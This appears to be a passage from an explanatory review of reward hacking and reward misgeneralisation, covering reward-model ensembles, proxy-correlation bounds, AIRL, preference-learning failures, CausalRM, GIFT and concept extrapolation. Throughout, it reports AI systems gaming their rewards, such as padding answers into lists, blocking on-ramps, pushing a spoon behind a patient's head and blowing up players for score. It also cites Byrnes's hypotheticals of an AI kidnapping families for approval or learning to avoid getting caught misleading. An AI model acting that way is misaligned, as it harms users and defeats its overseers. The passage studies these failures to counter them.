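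But some faults survived. When the researchers trained a language model to be helpful, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. In the summarising task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. All the members gave higher scores to lists and longer summaries, so combining their scores could not correct these faults. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads the language model to produce outputs very unlike the comparison data, for which all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

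### Why agreement is weak evidence

Adding more members does not solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J reward models whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ. The error in their mean score then has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

If ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and 100 models reduce it only to 0.505σ², about the same as two independent models would.

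Optimisation makes the leftover error more harmful. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the mean score overrates that answer on average by at most about √(2v log K), provided very large errors are rare and the models have no constant bias. With 1,000 answers, the limit is 2.6σ for the hundred correlated models and 0.4σ for a hundred independent ones.

The scores also cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives an answer 7 points. The answer may deserve 7, or it may deserve 4 and every model may overrate it by 3. Both cases produce the same scores and no disagreement between the models. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling such cases apart requires an outside check or further assumptions. A single noisy check cannot measure shared error, because its own mistakes look like mistakes that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two checks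 whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate judge.

Ensembles also take a lot of compute for large language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead proposes training one reward model to predict a range for each score, with a guarantee about how often the range is right, and using that range in GRPO training. Such guarantees normally hold for cases like the calibration data, but reinforcement learning moves the policy away from them.

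### Discounting doubtful rewards

Singha uses uncertainty to shrink the value of actions during training. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_m. Three simulated human annotators also rate the action, and σ_h is the standard deviation of their ratings. With the settings in the main experiments, the agent prefers the action with the highest

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}.$$

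A certain value of 8 stays at 8, while a value of 12 with a total uncertainty of 1 falls to 6.

The main test was a 10-by-10 grid in which the goal gave 10 points and three traps gave a misleading 4 points each. In the last 100 episodes of training, an ordinary deep Q-learning agent visited traps about 4,290 times, while Singha's agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Three conservative methods that don't measure uncertainty about the reward did no better than the ordinary agent.

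It is less clear that the cautious agent completed its task. Walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8 points per episode after step penalties, but this agent averaged 1.23. Singha attributes the low figure to avoiding the traps, but it also suggests that the agent seldom reached the goal. In a 6-by-6 grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, which is the total penalty for wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. The observed return there was 9.1, which fits an agent that did reach the goal, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.

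The simulation also made the traps easier to detect, because one annotator's ratings were much noisier at traps than elsewhere. But this explains only part of the result, since in the smaller grid an agent that ignored the annotators' disagreement visited traps 4 times, compared with 16 for the ordinary agent and about 0 for the full method.

The formula's ranking of actions also depends on where zero is set. Dividing a negative value by a number above 1 moves it closer to zero, so uncertainty makes bad actions look better. For example, an action worth −8 with a total uncertainty of 1 scores −4, which ranks it above an action worth −5 with no uncertainty. Singha's proofs that uncertainty always lowers an action's score assume positive values.

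### Staying close to known behaviour

An agent can stay near behaviour that people already know to be acceptable, instead of estimating how uncertain it is about each action. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic. The cars were trained to maximise average speed, which seems a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. The cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

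Their definition starts from a reference policy π₀, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is *r*-correlated with the true reward if the two have a correlation of *r* > 0 over the states and actions that π₀ visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\hat R - \hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}\cdot\frac{R^* - J^*(\pi_0)}{\sigma^*}\right] = r.$$

Returns here are averages per step, and σ̂ and σ* are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. The definition allows the rewards to differ by any amount in places π₀ never visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises such a proxy and gets a lower true return than π₀.

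The definition leads to a guarantee for any policy π that stays within the states and actions π₀ visits:

$$\frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_0)}{\sigma^*} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity χ² measures how far the policy's visits differ from those of π₀. Suppose π₀ spends 1% of its time in some state, and a new policy visits that state more often while its other visits shrink in proportion. If the new policy spends 10% of its time there, χ² is about 0.8, and if it spends 50%, χ² is about 24. Now suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy return rises by 0.5 standard deviations. With χ² = 0.25, the true return must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. With χ² = 1, the bound is −0.125 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

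The usual penalty in language model training compares the actions of two policies instead of the situations they reach. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at every step is a small change in action, but it eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response, but they can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

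Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties. The table shows median true returns, in thousands for traffic and glucose, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on visits (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
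| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In a language model test, where the comparisons coincide, training scored 16.94 with the χ² penalty, 16.81 with the usual KL penalty, and 9.16 with no penalty.

Training with the penalty on visits beat the reference policy in every task, but staying close to that policy limited the improvement more in some tasks than in others. The penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in glucose control, but 11% in pandemic control, where good policies presumably look very different from the reference. For each method, the table uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer would not have.

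Keeping a model close to its reference policy at one stage of training may not prevent reward hacking at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models kept closer to it during training on stored data hacked their rewards more during later online training.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) turns the guarantee above into a training method. The agent is trained to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy. As with minimax regret over environments, the agent plays against an opponent, but this opponent picks the reward instead of the environment.

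Any such reward has one part that follows the proxy and another that is unrelated to it. The opponent uses the unrelated part to penalise whatever the agent does more often than π₀. If we scale the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π₀, and call the agent's average proxy reward G, then the true return improves by at least

$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

standard deviations. With r = 0.8, G = 0.5 and χ² = 0.25, this guarantees an improvement of 0.40, whereas the earlier bound guaranteed 0.25. At χ² = 1 the two are nearly the same. In five environments, Liu, Sun and Zheng's agents did better under the worst reward than agents trained with the earlier penalty. Their returns were also higher on average and steadier across a wide range of correlations. But nothing limits how bad the worst reward can be in a state that π₀ never visits, so the guarantee excludes any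 policy that goes there.

Ordinary penalties already provide some of this caution. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) build on proofs that a KL penalty is equivalent to training against the worst reward in a particular set around the proxy. They point out that much of this set is redundant, because potential-based shaping changes a reward without changing how it ranks policies. For example, if two actions lead from one state to the same next state, subtracting a point from the reward for both does not make the agent's choice any harder. Keeping one reward from each group of equivalent ones raised average returns across eight simulated robot tasks and games by 39.0% with a KL penalty and by 17.6% with another common penalty. A few tasks with large scores account for much of the KL average, and the median gain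 with that penalty was about 25%.

Those returns used the original reward. The researchers also tested training with a wrong reward, shifted so that a walking robot could earn reward by moving backwards. After the largest shift in one test, their method scored −188 on the original reward and the standard method scored −260. Their robot had scored over 3,000 without any shift, so the method reduced the damage slightly but did not produce a robot that walked.

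### Choosing the candidates

All these methods need a set of plausible rewards, and their protection is only as good as that set. If none of the three candidates in the lava example had given lava an extra penalty, the robot would have been certain that lava was harmless, and more careful planning over the same candidates would not have helped.

An agent can easily exclude the true reward from the possibilities it considers if it describes the world in the wrong terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if their robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wanted. Their method also assumes that designers make random errors, so it may misread a designer who makes the same mistake every time.

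*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common way to widen the set is to include everything within a fixed distance of the estimated objective, but somebody has to choose that distance. A small set may exclude the true reward, while a large one makes the agent guard against rewards that nobody would want. The correlation *r* poses the same difficulty, because measuring it requires some trustworthy information about the true reward.

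Even a good set of candidate reward functions can make an agent too cautious. If unfamiliar terrain might be either lava or a pot of gold, a worst-case planner avoids it, because one candidate that rates it badly outweighs any number that rate it well. This is tolerable for a robot that can take a short detour, but not for one whose task requires it to do something new.

### When asking a person helps

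A person can sometimes remove the uncertainty that makes an agent choose between recklessness and paralysis. In the lava example, suppose the robot can ask whether lava carries an extra penalty. It then takes the short route if the answer is no and the detour if the answer is yes, for an average return of about −8.7. The cautious robot earned −14 without asking, so the answer is worth about 5.3 points. If the detour took only 3 cells, the robot would take it whatever the answer, so asking would use a person's time without changing the route.

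*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the agent ask the designer questions. Singha also describes an agent that defers a decision when its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold, and suggests dividing the uncertainty by the size of the expected value, so that the agent asks when its uncertainty is large relative to the stakes. With this rule, the agent would ask many questions about actions worth almost nothing. The lava example suggests it would be better to decide whether to ask based on how much the answer could improve the agent's choice.

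The person must also know the answer. An engineer can tell a robot that lava is dangerous, but if the engineer cannot detect a fault in some code, asking them about it will only confirm the mistake. A test that runs the code may then be more useful than a second opinion.

Cases in which the agent has no doubt are the hardest. When every reward model in an ensemble scores lists higher, their agreement gives the agent no reason to ask whether people want lists. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing questions by ensemble disagreement trained a language reward model no better than choosing them at random. Developers therefore need to check some outputs the agent is confident about, especially those with unusually high scores, because optimisation will favour those outputs even if their scores are wrong.

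## Rewards that carry over to new environments and new concepts

Asking questions and checking outputs can correct a faulty reward, but both take people's time and require someone to know the right answer. An agent would do better to learn what a preference is about in the first place. Someone who walks the same way to the shop every day probably cares about the shop, not the route. A robot that watched this person could learn to value either one, and nobody would notice the difference until the path closed.

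### Learning the destination without the route

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, but many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Some of these rewards depend on the training environment, like the learned advantage that kept a robot pushing against a wall. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) proposed a way to learn a reward that does not depend on the training environment.

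Their method, AIRL, trains two networks against each other. A policy imitates the expert, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the policy:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here f is a function that the discriminator learns. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so f acts as the reward and the other term encourages varied actions. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can't distinguish between them, so D is ½ and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Under the paper's model of the expert, this is the expert's advantage function, which can fail as a reward when the environment changes.

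Fu and colleagues therefore split f into parts:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The h terms have the form of potential-based shaping and can account for whatever depends on where the agent goes next, while g depends only on the current state. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, the learned g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant. Developers can then discard h and train a new policy on g in the new environment.

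To see why the restriction on g works, suppose g differs from the true reward by some amount φ(s) but leads to the same behaviour. The difference must then be a shaping term, so for some potential Φ,

$$\varphi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

for every action available in *s*. The left side does not depend on the action, so all the states that can follow *s* must have the same potential. If chains of such links connect every state to every other, Φ is the same everywhere and φ is a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. Fu and colleagues call this requirement on the environment the decomposability condition.

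A chessboard shows what can happen without it. Suppose an agent must move one square horizontally or vertically at each step. Every move changes the colour of its square, so no square leads to both a white and a black one. With γ = 0.9, the learned reward could wrongly add 9 points on each white square and subtract 10 on each black one. The errors cancel over each pair of moves, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. But if the agent can later stand still, it can stay on a white square and collect 9 extra points a step. Letting it stand still during training would link the two colours and rule this reward out.

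Making a reward depend only on the state isn't enough to make it safe. In the earlier three-state example, such a reward, fitted to comparisons, came out as pure value and trapped the agent one step from its goal. The theorem rules out that outcome because it assumes that the learned reward reproduces the expert's behaviour in training, and the expert would not have stopped there.

### What transferred in the experiments

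Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and an agent trained on it acted optimally after they replaced all the transition probabilities. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered an advantage function, and the agent did only slightly better than chance in the changed world.

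In a maze, the demonstrations went round the left side of a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that the only way round was on the right. Only AIRL with the restricted reward consistently reached the goal. The alternatives favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test changed the agent's body. The expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the new ant had two shrunken, disabled front legs. When trained on AIRL's restricted reward, the new ant turned its body and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130. An ant trained on the true reward scored 316, while one that reused a policy copied from the expert scored −59 and did not move forward. The learned reward therefore carried over to the new body better than the copied policy did, but it led to less than half the score achieved with the true reward.

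The restriction is a disadvantage when the true reward depends on actions, for instance because it penalises effort. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) lists a state-only true reward among AIRL's assumptions. In imitation tests where the environment stayed the same, the restricted version scored 892 on a simulated running cheetah and the unrestricted version scored 1,840. These tasks may penalise effort, which would explain part of the gap.

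### Rewards that depend on incidental features

The maze and ant experiments changed the effects of the agent's actions, but not the kinds of things it encountered. A reward that depends only on the state can still depend on the wrong features of that state.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient and scratching a patient's itch. They fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons that a program had generated from the true reward, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

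| Task | Reward model correct on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor optimisation does not explain these failures. In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. In the feeding task, the averages were 277 and 124, respectively.

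In nearly all the training clips for the feeding robot, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. If the spoon's position is measured in centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 is best and 10 is worse than 2. A reward for being close to zero fits these clips, and so does a reward for making the number as small as possible. At −10 the spoon is behind the patient's head, where the first reward is lower than at 0 but the second is higher. The reward model had learned something close to the second, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head and even past it.

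The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. High joint speeds had been weakly correlated with high reward in training, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. That weight made little difference at normal speeds, but a fast enough spin earned more reward than reaching the target.

Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help much with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward model had used it wrongly. Removing a relevant input did harm. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot spilled it while bringing the spoon to the mouth, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward without observing the food still succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was needed to learn the goal but not to carry it out.

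The itch-scratching task was harder to fix. More comparisons, a larger network, fewer irrelevant inputs and error-free preferences all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. The reward model already had every measurement it needed, but a successful scratch depends on several of them at once, including contact, force and movement since the last contact. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input for the missing concept, which recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

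They also tried penalising the agent for leaving the training data, but performance got worse because the penalty came from another learned network, which the agent also exploited. Laidlaw and colleagues later had more success with a similar penalty.

### Separating style from quality

Reward models for language models can learn many incidental features, such as length, headings and flattery. The most direct remedy is to change the data so that these features no longer predict which answer is better. For example, if the longer answer is better in 80 of 100 comparisons, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer is right 80% of the time. If developers add a second version of each comparison with the lengths reversed but the quality unchanged, the longer answer is better in 100 of 200 comparisons, and the same reward model is right only half the time.

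This works if developers anticipate that length could be a problem and can change it without changing quality. Some other methods need the same foresight, such as ODIN (2024), which gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, point out that developers can't anticipate every feature a language model might exploit. Their method, CausalRM, tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features without requiring developers to list them.

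CausalRM divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part feeds into the reward, and training penalises it for carrying more information than necessary. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation, which prevents the method from throwing information away.

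The researchers trained reward models on mathematical answers and then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The "new sets" in the table are five collections of problems from outside the training data.

| Reward model | Correct comparisons, familiar sets | Correct comparisons, new sets | Trained model's correct answers, familiar sets | Trained model's correct answers, new sets |
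|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM did best in every column, though its lead over GoalRM in the trained model's answers was only 1 to 1.5 points. InfoRM, an earlier method that also limits how much information reaches the reward, was almost as accurate as the standard reward model, but the model trained on it gave very poor answers. As with the robots, the reward's accuracy on comparisons barely predicted this failure.

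A more direct test added an incidental phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in conversational training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in front of both. Compared with the same models trained on clean data, the standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on familiar kinds of conversation, InfoRM lost 4.0 and CausalRM lost 1.7.

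This is a good result, but it is not clear why the method achieves it, because nothing in the objective identifies what causes a preference. The planted phrase predicted preferences in the training data, and training pushes anything that predicts preferences out of the non-causal part. In principle, then, the phrase belongs in the causal part, where it can affect the reward. The limit on information gives no obvious reason to drop the phrase either, because it is simple and predicted preferences well. Going by the phrase alone, and guessing when it didn't distinguish the answers, would have been right 80% of the time in training. Reward models trained on the clean data were right only about 71% to 72% of the time on familiar conversations.

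### Using a person's intent

GIFT, which targets the laptop and modelling-clay errors described earlier, gets its extra information from a language model's general knowledge. Amin and colleagues leave the learned reward unchanged and change how the robot describes a new situation before applying the reward to it.

The method gives GPT-4o demonstrations and, for contrast, the paths a simple planner would have taken in the same scenes, both as measurements with descriptions in words. GPT-4o then writes down what the person seems to be trying to achieve, such as packing art supplies. When the robot encounters new objects, GPT-4o matches each one to a training object that has the same role in that goal, or marks it as irrelevant. With no retraining, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush then scores a path that carries modelling clay as though it carried the paintbrush.

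The four simulated tasks were placing a mug, sweeping objects away from a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer, with more than 50 objects in all. The backpack task had versions for art supplies and reading material, and the drawer task had versions for valuables and electronics. The researchers measured how often each method predicted which of two paths the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by about 7% on the mug and spill tasks and by about 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks.

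Most of the difference comes from the other methods' errors. Matching by appearance or by the meaning of words treated a broomstick and a toothbrush as similar to a paintbrush, but did not treat modelling clay as similar to it. It also treated a paper ring as similar to a diamond ring. GPT-4o without the inferred goal often missed relevant objects because it had no information about which similarity mattered. On a real robot arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone, as the person would have wanted.

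GIFT depends on GPT-4o choosing the right level of generality, and Amin and colleagues report that this level can vary unpredictably. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies", but only the broader goal includes clay. The method doesn't measure its confidence or decline to answer when it is unsure. It also received the names of all the objects, which a home robot would have to identify from camera images.

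The paper proves that if the matched objects are similar enough, the score from matching is close to the score the learned reward would have given the unfamiliar object directly. But that direct score is unreliable, so being close to it is no evidence that the score from matching is right.

### When the agent's concepts change

Modelling clay is a new object, but it fits the existing meaning of "art supplies". Sometimes the features or concepts behind a goal break down and no longer fit the world. Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on riggable reward learning, calls this model splintering in the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022). His example is the ether, the substance that physicists once believed carried light. An agent whose goal referred to the ether would need to work out what that goal means in a physics without it. This is more demanding than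 the representation drift described earlier, in which an agent's understanding of its terms changes and the agent simply carries on.

Armstrong proposes that an agent should notice when its estimate of the reward no longer makes sense, and extend it cautiously. A small video game called "Humans" shows how this could work. People enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right side. The player can make the person at the front drill through an obstacle or explode, with the explosion killing that person and anyone nearby. The true reward is the number of people saved. Each rescue also lengthens a yellow score bar, and each explosion displays a large yellow frowning face to remind human players that they have made a mistake.

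1. **Learning a reward.** A person played several games, and the labels marked each moment when somebody escaped. A network learned to recognise these moments and was almost perfectly accurate on examples it had not trained on.

2. **Going wrong.** The network had mostly learned to detect the growing score bar, which is a much simpler pattern than a person leaving the screen. The frowning face covered the bar in yellow and produced an even higher reward. An agent trained on this reward blew everybody up.

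3. **Noticing.** The agent collected the frames in which its own play had earned high reward and compared them with the high-reward frames from the person's games. A classifier could tell the two sets apart almost at once. It needed longer to tell early levels of the game from later ones, so the difference was larger than an ordinary change of level would produce.

4. **Building an alternative.** The difference alone didn't prove an error, since the agent might have found a clever new way to save people. It could have stopped to ask. Instead, it fitted a second reward, adding its own suspicious frames to the training data as examples of low reward. The best policy for this second reward was to drill constantly, which is close to the best way to play. The classifier also had trouble telling the resulting high-reward frames from the person's.

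5. **Acting cautiously.** The agent then had two candidate rewards and trained on combinations of them. Maximising the lower of the two saved nearly everyone. A plain average gave unstable results, because one reward favoured saving people and the other favoured blowing them up. An average that gave the original reward twice the weight was disastrous.

The agent needed no new labels after the first step and no understanding of what a person is, but it assumed that high reward should look the way it did in training. It would therefore also mark down a real improvement, such as a new exit that saved people faster, and it could do the same for a harmless change of scenery.

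A reader who reran the experiment found that the second reward fixed the agent's behaviour but not the underlying concept. Artificial frames in which the bar grew but nobody escaped scored 0.58 under the original reward and 0.60 under the corrected one. Frames in which somebody escaped but the bar stayed still scored close to zero under both. The agent's own play could not provide the evidence needed to correct this, because in the real game the bar always grows when somebody escapes. The reader therefore edited as few as 40 frames to show an escape with a still bar, and labelled them as rewards. The score for such frames rose, and in that run the score for a growing bar alone fell from 0.52 to 0.19, though nobody had labelled any frame of that kind as bad.

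This is the same remedy as reversing the lengths of answers, and it worked because somebody knew which two features to separate. No general method exists yet. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) lists solutions to the components of the problem among a research programme's planned outputs.

### Updating values too much or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns roughly as a brain does. One process improves its picture of the world, and another never stops adjusting its desires to fit its rewards.

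If the second process runs indefinitely, the agent's desires come to match the reward function too closely, including its errors. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, an agent that has learned this thoroughly might kidnap people's families to get their approval. If the agent instead stops updating its desires at some point while it goes on learning facts, it has to apply fixed desires to situations that its training never covered, and nothing corrects it if it applies them badly. In these terms, reward hacking comes from updates that make the agent's desires worse, and goal misgeneralization comes from a lack of updates.

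Stopping early would work if the agent learned the intended goal first and the errors later, just as a statistical model fits a simple trend before it fits the noise. Byrnes doubts that the intended goal is usually simpler. For example, "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the agent to keep track of what others believe. Byrnes expects the agent to learn the worse rule first, because catching the agent is what directly annoys people.

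A more selective approach would block some updates and allow others, which Byrnes thinks human social instincts already do. *Reward Function Design* uses the example of a brain whose inherited reward function can detect a spider only when it is in view. Closing one's eyes would then bring relief, and an ordinary learner would come to treat an unseen spider as harmless. But suppose the brain also learns to predict its own alarm, updates that prediction only when a spider is in view, and lets the prediction trigger the alarm by itself. Merely believing that a spider is nearby would then feel bad, and the fear would persist when the spider was out of view. Byrnes suggests that compassion for people who are far away works in a similar way.

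This reward persists when its usual sign disappears, but the same mechanism can preserve mistakes. Someone terrified of harmless garden spiders may see thousands without becoming calmer, because the fear reinforces itself.

Blocking updates also makes an agent's final desires depend on the order in which it acquired them, which makes the agent harder to predict. Byrnes considers this a lesser danger than the fact that desires refer to concepts, which change as an agent learns. Suppose that developers have made an agent want "human flourishing", and it considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. What people mean by flourishing partly supports this and partly counts against it. A person would think it over, repeatedly consulting their feelings. An agent without such feelings might decide almost at random, or reject every option and do nothing. It might also replace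 the old concept with new ones that it has no feelings about.

According to Byrnes, people may underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When they ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they are asking whether they approve of it, so the word seems to extend easily to any case. The agent would use the word without access to their approval.

A commenter on the post disputes this, pointing out that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, drawing on human writing and later training. The commenter also argues that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, not innate instinct. For most of history, few people objected to slavery, though many saw the suffering it caused. If so, inherited feelings such as Byrnes's compassion are less reliable than the argument suggests, and they aren't the only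 way to extend a value well. Byrnes answers that language models do well on science-fiction cases because their training text is full of science fiction, and that truly new situations will still arise. Neither side has an experiment that settles this, and it's hard to see how one could, since people have already begun to consider any case the experimenters think of.

### Choosing between extensions that fit the same past

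In Armstrong's game, a reward for escapes and a reward for a growing score bar fitted the training frames equally well. As in the ambiguous training environments described earlier, more data of the same kind could not have distinguished the two, so choosing between them requires some other basis.

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, machine learning usually favours the simplest, but the simplest reward was wrong in both the game and the feeding task. Simplicity depends on the concepts a learner already has. "The robot scratched the itch" is a complicated function of forces and positions, but a simple rule for a learner with an input that records whether it happened. Better concepts could therefore make the simplest reward more likely to be the right one.

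Assumptions about the form of the reward can also determine which reward an agent learns when many explain the expert's behavior equally well. AIRL's restriction leaves only one, up to a constant. This works when developers know what kind of ambiguity they face and the assumption is true. General knowledge of people helps in a wider range of cases, as GIFT showed with the clay and the paper ring, but that knowledge comes from what people have already said and done.

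New evidence is better when people can judge the new case. The agent could look for situations where its candidate rewards conflict, as Armstrong's agent did by comparing frames, and ask someone about them. Developers would then not have to guess in advance which features to separate.

Asking people may not settle the case of the unhappy fundamentalist. They disagree about it, and one person's answer might change with the order in which they consider the arguments. Their past choices may not contain an answer for any method to recover. Somebody then has to decide how the value should extend to the new case, and an agent that mistakes its own extrapolation for what people already valued would be making that decision for them.
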